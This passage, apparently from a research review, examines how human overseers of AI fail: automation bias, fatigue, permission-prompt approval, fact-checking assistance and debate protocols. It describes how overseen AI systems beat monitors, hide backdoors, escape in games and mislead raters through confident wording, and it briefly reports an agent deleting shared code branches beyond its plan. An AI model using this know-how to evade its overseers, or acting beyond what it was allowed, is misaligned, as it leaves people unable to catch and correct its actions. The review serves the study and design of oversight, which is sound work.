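*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* gives a more reassuring result. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, and on some scans the AI marked an aneurysm where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated those scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false AI findings. The figure for moderately experienced readers fell from 18 to 14, while for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. With so few readers, the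 difference between the two studies could easily be due to who took part.

A miss rate measured in lay people is therefore a poor estimate of an expert's, but it indicates which weaknesses to test experts for. Teaching experts about AI may not be enough to protect them. In another study in Sánchez's review, a model's wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

### From short sessions to careers

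*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) looked for a decline in vigilance during real work, using 360 experts' decisions on mammograms from more than a million women in England.

The share of cancers that experts detected stayed about the same across 200 cases examined without a break of 20 minutes or more. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because of fewer false alarms, and the average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds. Two experts examined each woman's mammograms, and in about half the cases they worked through the batch in opposite orders. Both showed the same trend, so easier cases coming later can't explain it.

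In signal detection terms, the experts' criterion became stricter while their sensitivity hardly changed. The stricter criterion may have led to few extra missed cancers because the experts started out recalling many women with only slight signs of disease. A similar study in Norway, where radiologists may have started from a different criterion, found that false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases, but detected cancers also fell, by about 5%.

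Laboratory results can therefore exaggerate a weakness as well as miss one. But these experts chose their own pace and breaks, which a rater working to a quota can't do, and they read for only a few hours, which is too short to show how years of the work would affect them. In the colonoscopy study, which is closer to a test of long-term change, performance got worse.

### From announced to unannounced tests

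Forensic laboratories have to test their analysts, who usually know which cases are tests. According to *Blind testing in firearms*, this may inflate their accuracy, because people can behave differently when they know someone is testing them. Other researchers have criticised the tests for being too easy. In 2009, the US National Academy of Sciences recommended disguising tests as ordinary casework.

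Airport security suggests how large the difference might be. The officers in Riz à Porta and colleagues' study knew to expect fake threat images from time to time, and they detected 88% of them. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite an undercover operation in which screeners missed more than 70% of mock knives, guns and explosives. The undercover team may have hidden its items better than a computer that places images at random, so surprise may not be the main reason for the gap. Anthropic's 1,053 testers were somewhere between these two groups, because they knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for.

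### The gap in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the outcome of oversight depends on the ability of each side. They had language models play four games in which one side oversees the other, and matched models of different strengths against each other. From the results, they gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one as overseer and one as the overseen system. Elo ratings come from chess. If the overseer's rating is G and the overseen system's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

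1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%, and an overseer 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, for which they used its rating on Chatbot Arena. They expected a model's skill at a game to stay flat until the model is capable enough to play, rise in a straight line, and level off once there is nothing more to gain. The lines they fitted gave the following estimates for an overseen system 400 points above the overseer in general ability:

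| Game | Overseer's task | Which side gains more from greater ability | Estimated chance of successful oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the player with a secret hostile role | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | Overseer | 51.7% (guessing gives about 50%) |
| Backdoor Code | Flag programs with a hidden fault | Overseen system | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Overseer | 9.4% |

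The estimates already assume the best available chain of oversight, in which a trusted model may check a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. They are projections from the fitted lines, not observed results. The models date from early 2025 or before, so applying the lines to current systems requires further extrapolation. Chatbot Arena ratings also measure ability imperfectly.

All the overseers were AI models. A person's ability, unlike theirs, doesn't rise with each new generation of models, so the success of human oversight depends on how fast the overseen system improves at the game. Suppose a person wins half the time against one model, and the next model is 400 points higher in general ability. If its rating in the game also rises by 400, the person will win 9% of the time. If it rises by 200, the person will win 24%, and if it doesn't rise, the person will still win half.

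By that standard, Debate and Wargames look encouraging, because the overseen models' ratings hardly rose with ability. In Backdoor Code the ratings rose steeply, but this was because stronger models wrote more hidden faults that worked, not because they hid them better. The overseers were about as likely to catch a working fault from a strong model as from a weak one.

The experiment provides less evidence about which weaknesses stronger models will use. In Wargames, an AI narrator rated how far each model relied on eight kinds of strategy, and strong and weak models had roughly similar profiles. This is some evidence that stronger models will exploit the same weaknesses as today's models. However, Engels and colleagues chose the eight kinds beforehand, so the ratings would not have revealed a new kind of strategy. The models were also playing a role in a story and had not been trained to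 get past a real overseer.

### Unfamiliar errors and shared flaws

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to expect new kinds of error. It considers a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on making AI safe, and people review the results before deciding whether the next model is safe to use. It argues that this plan could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

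Part of the argument is that training for approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch, as happened on a small scale in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Another part is that AI systems may make mistakes that people wouldn't, so reviewers don't look for them. For example, an agent might put a test of whether a model is scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this. Reviewers can easily check for such a mistake once someone has pointed it out, but Bowkis and colleagues expect others to be subtler. Some results might also depend on arguments that no person can follow.

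If they are right, a list of the bad items that overseers miss will quickly go out of date. The human tendencies behind those misses, such as trust in confident wording or in a system that is usually right, may last much longer.

Bowkis and colleagues also warn that many pieces of evidence can share a hidden flaw. Suppose ten papers each suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be one in ten billion. But if all ten depend on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, that chance is at least 5%. Papers by copies of one AI model are especially likely to share assumptions, and human reviewers also share biases.

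Studies of overseers may also share a flaw. Experimenters can count misses only on questions whose answers they know, so their results leave out questions that nobody can yet answer. Scalable oversight is ultimately meant for those questions. If people make different mistakes on them, more studies of this kind would not reveal it.

### Whether stronger helpers will make up the difference

Stronger AI systems can also help overseers. The best evidence comes from a Swedish trial, included in Sánchez's review, that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. AI support reduced the miss rate from 26% to 20% and reading work by 44%, while the false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. Greater suspicion alone would have raised false alarms, so the AI improved the radiologists' sensitivity.

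Research on debate also offers some support. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models in place of human judges and found that the judges became more accurate when the debaters were stronger, though the improvement was smaller than in earlier studies.

But people don't always do better with a capable helper. In a trial of open-ended diagnosis, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A model trained for the approval of an overseer and helper together may also come to rely on whatever both of them miss, whereas cancers don't adapt to the AI that looks for them.

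To find out which effect is larger, researchers could give people the same kind of task with several generations of models, upgrading both the overseen system and the helper each time. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of tasks with known answers: questions that experts can settle but the participants can't, and research problems that people solved after the model's training data ended. They also propose having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a set of research papers while another team tries to find them with AI help. The helpers' improvement is the larger effect if people using them miss fewer errors with each generation without raising more false alarms, and the smaller one if they miss more.

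Such a study is feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 30% to 20%, the researchers would need about 290 independent judgements of bad items in each condition. They should also test people without the helper, in case their own skills decline as the doctors' may have. To test the original inference directly, they could use the results from one generation of models to predict which human weaknesses will account for most misses in the next, and publish the prediction before the new model arrives.

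## Changing the overseer's task to fit the measured weaknesses

Phishing training has done little to change how people behave, and overseers will probably have the same habits of attention and trust when they oversee stronger models. The designers of an oversight protocol can change the task more easily than they can change these habits. They can choose what overseers see, in what order and how often, and which decisions reach a person. The right change depends on the weakness, and some changes reduce misses only by causing more false alarms.

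### When people and AI do better together

In the usual arrangement, an AI system proposes an answer and a person makes the final decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Nearly all of them used this arrangement.

On average, the pairs did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two by 0.23. The result depended on which was better. When people were better alone, the pair beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better alone, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. One experiment in the review used the same design for several tasks and shows both patterns:

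| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, having a person make the final decision will help less as models improve, unless the person's task changes too. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

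*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the same team's analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract results from 420 papers. Pairs again did better than people alone but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, this time by 0.35 standard deviations. The second comparison uses only 171 results because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This last comparison is exploratory, and experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways, but it's a reason to give overseers a part they do well instead of a veto over everything.

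People can also trust an AI system too little. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment with a diagnostic tool that was more accurate than two thirds of radiologists. Giving radiologists its predictions did not improve their average performance, and they often overrode it when it was confident. A protocol that made these radiologists more sceptical could worsen their performance, so an organisation needs to know whether its overseers trust the AI too much or too little before it changes their task.

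### Answering first and other ways to force thought

One remedy for overseers who trust the AI too much is cognitive forcing, designing the task so people have to stop and think before they decide. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

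Buçinca and colleagues compared three designs that didn't show an AI's suggestion right away with designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and with no AI at all. In one of the three, people answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change their minds. In another, they waited 30 seconds for it, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

| Choice of ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
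|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, though people who had never seen a suggestion still did much better on those pictures. Overall accuracy barely changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the pictures, so always following it would have scored 75%. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and about 67% of the time with cognitive forcing. Cognitive forcing therefore led people to reject more wrong suggestions and probably a few more right ones, which is useful if an overseer's misses do more harm than false alarms, but not if the only goal is the highest score.

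The three versions did not differ measurably, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a delay. Other evidence suggests that answering first gives limited protection. In a study by Recchia and colleagues, participants recorded a probability before they read GPT-4's answer, but still became more confident in its wrong answers as they researched.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin found that experts also give up positions they have already taken. Fifty professional analysts worked with an AI agent on a statistical analysis that ended in a policy recommendation. At each of four decisions, the agent argued for one of two defensible options, chosen by coin flip. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they had already taken a side, the agent's influence made them 53 percentage points more likely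 to switch.

Neither option was wrong, so the analysts' choices weren't errors, but they seemed largely unaware of the agent's influence. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's, and 77% repeated its arguments when they explained their choices, while only 15% mentioned the agent. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) presents the trial as a question about whether experts really make the decisions that matter. Recording what overseers think before they see the AI's answer would therefore be useful even if it didn't change their decisions, because it would show how much the AI had changed their views.

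Cognitive forcing also reduces goodwill. Buçinca and colleagues found that people did worst when the AI was wrong if they were using the designs they liked and trusted most. The benefit was also uneven. Among people who enjoy demanding mental work, the share who got both the ingredient and its replacement right when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

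Paid raters have to put up with an annoying design, but many approvers can turn it off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have used the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A 30-second wait before every command would probably lead more users to do the same. It makes more sense to reserve the delay for the few commands that could do serious damage.

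### Breaks and workload caps

If overseers miss more as they tire, the obvious remedy is to give them less to do. In Anthropic's test of 1,053 professional testers, approvers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so a lighter workload could roughly triple the share that tired approvers catch.

Even if a cap on prompts removed fatigue altogether, so that approvers always performed as they did early in a session, they would still miss 830 of every 1,000 dangerous commands. Without the cap, they would miss about 950 of every 1,000 that came late in a session, so the cap would prevent about 13% of those late misses. Over whole sessions, the testers missed 864 of every 1,000, and reducing that to 830 would prevent only 4% of their misses.

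A cap is therefore worthwhile for approvers who face long runs of prompts, especially if the work is easy to share out. But it can't make permission prompts a dependable safeguard, because whatever caused most of the misses was already present when the session began. Some testers may have started out tired, so rested people might catch more than 17%, but they would have to catch several times as many to change this conclusion.

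Evidence from other jobs supports limiting the pace of work more than its duration. Airport officers got worse at detecting fake threats under a heavy workload but not under a light or average one. Mammography experts in England detected about as many cancers late in a run of 200 cases as at the beginning. Both groups had some control over when they stopped.

Caps also leave more work unchecked. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even the company's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce. That is 20 hours of a 40-hour week, so someone limited to four hours of reading a week could check only a fifth of it. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, which saves time but limits what they see to what the tools show them.

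### Fewer prompts with more information

Removing harmless prompts shortens the queue and makes dangerous prompts a larger share of it. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 commands, of which 10 are dangerous, and an automatic filter allows 900 of the harmless ones. The approver then sees only 100 prompts, and the dangerous share rises from 1% to 10%, which should weaken the prevalence effect.

The filter also makes it practical for approvers to be strict. By the rough estimate of sensitivity from Anthropic's figures, approvers who caught half the dangerous commands would also refuse about 22% of the harmless ones they saw, which comes to about 218 needless refusals without the filter and about 20 with it. All this depends on the filter not letting dangerous commands through, because nobody would review them.

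Approvers miss some threats because the prompt leaves out information they need. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players decide whether to allow an agent's commands. Over 40,000 plays, they missed a third of the threats. The game's creator partly blames missing context. For example, a request to read a developer's shell settings file is far more dangerous if the file contains passwords for online services, but the prompt doesn't show whether it does.

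A better prompt might give approvers facts they would lack even when rested and alert. When Anthropic worked to reduce its automated check's miss rate, the main improvement was to give the check more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. A prompt could give an approver the same kind of information, such as that a command would delete the only copy of a file.

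Seeded tests with feedback could also let approvers see dangerous commands more often. But the students in Becker and colleagues' study improved only on the kind of target they had practised, and immediate feedback helped little in the phishing trials. An organisation that seeds dangerous commands should therefore vary them widely and test approvers on kinds it has never used for practice.

### Judging plans instead of single steps

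Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its permission prompts. This could mean that people pay more attention to plans, which show a whole approach instead of one line of code.

The rejection rate doesn't show whether users notice dangerous plans. Suppose 10 plans in 1,000 are dangerous. A user who rejects 390 harmless plans and misses all 10 dangerous ones has the same 39% rejection rate as a user who rejects 380 harmless plans and catches all 10 dangerous ones. Even someone who rejected 39% of plans at random would catch about four of the 10. To find out how well people detect bad plans, researchers would need to insert known faults into some plans and compare how often users reject them with how often they reject similar plans without faults.

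Herdağdelen and colleagues' trial gives some reason for doubt. The analysts were experts making the kind of choice a plan contains, such as which method to use, and they usually went along with the agent even though the choices affected the result. Both options were defensible, so the trial doesn't show that they would have accepted a bad one.

A plan can also look harmless but go wrong when the agent carries it out. "Clean up old branches" is a reasonable plan, but the agent in Anthropic's earlier example deleted branches from a shared copy of the code. A protocol in which people approve plans therefore needs a separate check that the agent's actions stay within them.

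Overseers may do better with tasks that are larger than a single command but small enough to check. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used an AI agent for a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and finished less as a result. The study is too small to establish how much the checking helped, but it suggests that rewarding staff for finished work will discourage them from checking it.

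### AI critics and fact-checkers

When overseers lack the knowledge or time to find a fault, another AI system may be able to point it out. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained language models at OpenAI to describe problems in AI-written code. These critics caught more bugs than people paid to review code. They also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as "flawless".

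The critics sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a reviewer to reject good code. Reviewers working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone but reported fewer imaginary ones.

In 2024, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguished two ways of combining people and AI. In rater assistance, an AI system helps a person reach a judgement. In hybridization, people and AI judge separately, and the protocol uses whichever judgement is likely to be more reliable on each item. Assistance can lead people to rely too much on the AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, which would defeat the purpose of having raters.

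The team's full results support this concern. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about it and gave a verdict. It checked each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that gave the most common verdict.

The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for a majority vote of raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. They are 14.6% of the total, so the majority vote's 10.8-point advantage on them adds about 1.6 points overall.

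Jain and colleagues then tested nine kinds of help for raters on the difficult sentences. Only one significantly improved average accuracy: showing the search results and quoted evidence without the AI's reasoning or verdict. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, raters with this help were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than unassisted raters (64.0% vs. 61.5%).

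Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, at 86%. But they did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong, which cancelled the benefit. Several warnings that the information could be misleading did not prevent this. Showing raters arguments for both verdicts neither helped nor harmed them, perhaps because they ignored the arguments.

Accuracy reached 91.3% when the protocol combined the AI's confident verdicts with the majority vote of raters who had seen only the evidence. Some of the improvement over 89.3% may be due to practice, because the unassisted ratings came from an earlier round and many of the same people could take part in both rounds.

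By a third round, practice had raised unassisted raters' accuracy across all the sentences from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them the evidence no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, reduced their accuracy. An organisation would therefore have to keep testing its assistance as raters gain experience, and not only when it upgrades the model. Researchers who did this work have since left Google DeepMind to found Sampura Research, a nonprofit that aims to build better judges from people and AI.

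If people see only the cases the AI fact-checker is uncertain about, they can't correct its confident errors, and the average accuracy doesn't show how many of these there are. The fact-checker made about 236 errors, of which about 111 were on the 280 sentences sent to people. The other 125 or so, more than half, were on sentences that nobody checked because the AI was confident, so even perfect raters could have raised accuracy only to about 93.5%. If developers trained a model on these combined judgements, it could learn to make the kinds of mistake that the fact-checker confidently accepts. Also sending people a random sample of the confident cases would help to reveal such mistakes.

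### Taking the decision away from people

Sometimes people do so badly at reviewing that the best change is to give the decision to an automated check. In Anthropic's test, the check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, while people refused 143. Having both review every command would have stopped only six more than the check alone, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, and would have interrupted the user at every step.

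These figures give little support to the usual argument for keeping people, which is that they will catch what the check misses. People refused 137 of the 937 commands that the check blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it allowed (5%). If their errors had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that got past the check were apparently harder for people too.

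But the test contained only commands that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous, so it doesn't measure how often developers working on their own projects would notice a danger that the check hadn't been trained to recognise. For example, a developer may know that a routine-looking database holds the only record of last month's orders, which the check couldn't learn from other people's commands.

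Some actions also skip the check altogether, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, so neither a person nor the check reviews them.

Removing the approver is therefore most justified for frequent, routine commands whose effects are easy to undo. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The check also returns control to the user if it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. This fits what researchers know about rare failures, because the person starts deciding once there is a sign of trouble. UK AISI similarly expects that when automated filters flag something and the response would have significant downsides, a person will have to confirm it.

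The other loss is accountability, since no one has approved the individual action. This loss is smaller if the approver couldn't have judged the command anyway, because according to Sterz and colleagues, such an approver can't properly answer for it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) object in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users, who rarely have the means to do it well.

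Automation can improve how responsibility is assigned if the company records who chose the check, who set its rules and who monitors its miss rate, but the people who use the agent remain responsible too. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, makes the same point about research, that scientists who delegate a task remain responsible for how the work is done. In Claude Code, the check is designed never to approve sending private code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally, which keeps a person clearly responsible.

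Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a company can't remove people from those altogether. Keeping a person who approves nearly everything would look like oversight but provide little protection. Warning that person about automation bias probably wouldn't be enough, judging by Jain and colleagues' raters, who relied too much on the AI's verdicts despite being warned.

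People who rarely decide may also lose the ability to decide well. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of automation erodes the skills that oversight requires, and they want developers and employers to design against this. An approver who hears from the agent only when the check has run into trouble would be out of practice when their judgment mattered most. Regular seeded cases could keep approvers in practice, provided they have time to read each one.

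Reviewing a random sample of the actions the check allowed would preserve some chance of finding new kinds of failure. But by the 3/n rule, reviewers would need to examine about 3,000 allowed actions to be 95% sure of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000, and they would still have to recognise it.

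## Protocols that assume some human judgements are wrong

All the remedies above depend on knowing what people get wrong. Shorter queues help tired approvers, and hiding the AI's verdict helps raters who trust it too much, but neither helps with a weakness that nobody has discovered. Some researchers therefore want protocols that stay reliable even if people are wrong about a small share of questions and nobody knows which ones.

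### An unknown share of wrong answers

UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* sets out a protocol for debates in which AI systems split a hard question into smaller ones until people can answer each directly. The protocol assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of these smaller questions. Asking more people or asking again deals with random errors, but if people are systematically wrong about a question, the protocol has to reach its conclusion through other questions.

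To test whether it can, the protocol lets an opponent decide which answers are wrong. One debater tries to establish a statement and the other, the opponent, tries to defeat it:

1. The opponent marks a set of questions, which can make up no more than a fraction ε of the total.
2. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to a person, the opponent may replace the answer.
3. The first debater wins only if the statement still holds.

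With perfect debaters, the first debater wins exactly when some argument for the statement would survive errors in any ε-fraction of the human judgements. The protocol can then test the opposite statement in the same way. If neither statement has such an argument, the protocol should report uncertainty.

Suppose people might have to answer any of 100 equally common questions, and ε is 2%, so the opponent can replace two answers. Five of the questions bear on whether a code change is safe, and a "yes" to any of them counts towards safety.

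| The change is safe if | People's answers | Replacements needed to defeat this | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five answers are yes | 5 yes | 1 | Uncertain |
| Most answers are yes | 5 yes | 3 | Safe |
| Most answers are yes | 4 yes, 1 no | 2 | Uncertain |

The first argument fails even though people answered yes every time, because one mistake would ruin it. The third would succeed if ε were 1%. This caution means the protocol also withholds many correct conclusions. In the first case, for example, the change was safe if people were right about all five questions.

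### Which questions ε refers to

Like any miss rate, ε depends on the mix of questions. A low ε on the questions people normally see does not protect against errors if debaters rewarded for winning learn to steer every debate towards the few questions that people get wrong.

Developers can record the questions that trained debaters ask and measure ε on those instead. These questions may be strange, and a low error rate on ordinary questions is no evidence that people answer strange ones well.

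A reader of UK AISI's proposal pointed out a problem with very broad populations of questions. In the example, the five relevant questions are 5% of the total. If there were 10,000 questions, those five would be only 0.05%, and an opponent allowed to replace 2% of answers could replace all five. The opponent could then overturn any conclusion that depended on people's answers. The population therefore has to be close to the subject of the debate.

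The opponent also has to mark the same questions throughout, but a list of every possible question would be too long to write down. UK AISI suggests a version of cross-examination in which a saved copy of the opponent decides whether each question is marked. The protocol resets the copy after every decision and tests it on a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't mark too many. The copy would need to have worked out a great deal in advance, which may be too hard in practice.

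### Pooling raters

The obvious way to reduce ε is to ask several people. If three raters each make mistakes 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. With five raters, this falls to 0.9%.

If the three raters share a weakness that causes them all to make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, the same as one rater alone. If half of each rater's mistakes are shared and the rest are independent, the majority is wrong about 5.8% of the time. Adding more raters could not bring this below 5%, because they would all still make the shared mistakes.

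Anthropic's test of permission prompts suggests that even very different reviewers can miss the same dangerous commands. People caught about 5% of the dangerous commands that the automated check missed, compared with 13.6% of dangerous commands overall. Anthropic published the counts but not this comparison. If people's misses had been unrelated to the check's, a result this low would have occurred less than 1% of the time. That probability assumes that the commands were all different, so the evidence is weaker if many testers saw the same few.

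The overlap would matter more with better reviewers. If people caught 60% of all dangerous commands and their misses were unrelated to the check's, 4.4% of those commands would get past both. The figure would rise to 8.5% if people were again only 0.38 times as likely to catch a command that the check had missed.

Pooling judgements works best when raters have different reasons for them. Showing all the raters the same AI answer first probably makes their mistakes more alike, as the narrow spread of scores in Recchia and colleagues' study suggests. An organisation could have some raters judge without seeing the AI's answer, then compare their judgements with those of the raters who saw it. Adding AI systems as raters may not help much if they come from the same developer. Bowkis and colleagues warn that existing protocols, including debate, have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that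 may share errors.

### Confidence and discussion

A majority vote ignores how confident each rater is. UK AISI asks whether developers could improve training by giving more weight to confident judgements, or less weight to raters whose confidence poorly predicts their accuracy.

There is some evidence that debate helps people correct their judgements. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people judged debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. The paper reports that their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debates to 57.6% after them, and that highly confident judgements after a debate were more reliable. People who began with low confidence benefited more. The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, but the increase there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

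If a protocol gives more weight to confident judgements, an opponent can exploit it by making people feel sure of something false. Suppose two raters are each 70% sure that a wrong answer is wrong, but the opponent has misled a third into being 95% sure that it is right. A majority vote rejects the answer. But if the protocol multiplies the raters' odds, the answer's odds of being right are 19 × (3/7)², or about 3.5 to 1, and the protocol accepts it.

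The system now has to mislead only one rater instead of two. If it misleads each of the three raters with an independent probability of 10%, it succeeds 27% of the time, compared with 2.8% under a majority vote and 10% with a single rater. These figures assume that misled raters are always very sure and the others never are. This assumption is pessimistic, but in experiments, confident wording and one-sided research have both made people surer of wrong answers.

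Weighting raters by their record on seeded items is safer than weighting them by their stated confidence, and limiting each rater's weight also reduces the risk. Even then, a rater with a good record on ordinary items may still be fooled by an answer designed to inspire confidence.

When raters discuss an item, one who has found a fault can show it to two others who missed it, whereas a vote would overrule that rater. But a persuasive rater can spread a mistake to everyone else. If raters record their own judgements before they talk, an organisation can use items with known answers to find out whether discussion corrects mistakes more often than it spreads them.

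### Prover-estimator debate

Earlier debate protocols had trouble with obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know there is a flaw but neither can find it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, address this by giving the debaters different jobs. The prover argues for an answer, and the estimator only has to say how likely each claim is:

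1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. If these imply a different probability for the original question, the prover gains by having named the direction of the error and loses by having named the wrong one.
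4. The prover picks a subclaim, and the debaters repeat the process on it. Later rounds carry larger rewards.
5. In the last round, a person judges a claim small enough to check directly, and the protocol compares the estimator's probability with that judgement.

Suppose the prover falsely claims that a huge number is prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, but finding a factor could be too hard for any computer. The prover names ten ranges that are equally likely to contain the smallest factor, and claims that none of them does. In an ordinary debate, the opponent would have to find the range that contains the factor. Here, the estimator can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false, and give each a 90% chance of being true. Together, these estimates imply that the number isn't prime. Whichever range the prover picks probably contains no factor, so the estimator is off by only 10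 percentage points. If the prover splits that range into ten again, the error shrinks to about one point, and the prover earns almost nothing.

The drawback is that the estimator can also defeat a sound argument by expressing a little doubt about many of its steps. Honest provers therefore need stable arguments, in which small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most δ, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρδ.

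Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. With 12 studies, 8 are favourable. Overturning 2 of the 8 at random gives each a 25% chance of being overturned but always removes the majority, so the argument is stable with ρ = 4. If an argument has 100 steps that must all be true, overturning one at random gives each step a 1% chance of changing but always defeats the conclusion, so ρ is 100.

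Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can earn a guaranteed minimum for stable arguments whose subclaims it can answer. They also prove that an estimator with somewhat more computing power can hold a dishonest prover below that amount on average. If only unstable arguments are available, the protocol rejects them even when they are correct, which makes it less useful but not less safe. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem's original definition of stability.

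Stability also affects how many debates training takes. In an ordinary debate with three rounds of 12 subclaims each, an opponent who picked subclaims at random would find a single hidden flaw about once in 12³, or 1,728, debates. With ρ = 4, the new protocol needs on the order of 4³, or 64, debates to provide a useful training signal. However, each additional subclaim per round multiplies the proof's limit on the estimator's computation by about eight, so the number of subclaims has to stay small.

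The proof assumes that the person's judgement in the last round is correct. Stability protects against small errors in the estimator's probabilities, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human error to future work. An argument based on many studies should be less affected by a few human mistakes than a long chain of reasoning would be, but researchers have not yet combined this protocol with the ε-fraction model.

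### Recent tests

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) ran prover-estimator debate with language models on questions about long texts. Stronger models replaced the human judge. Over about 100 rounds of training, the estimator's accuracy stayed near 60%, and the prover's rewards stayed mostly negative. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

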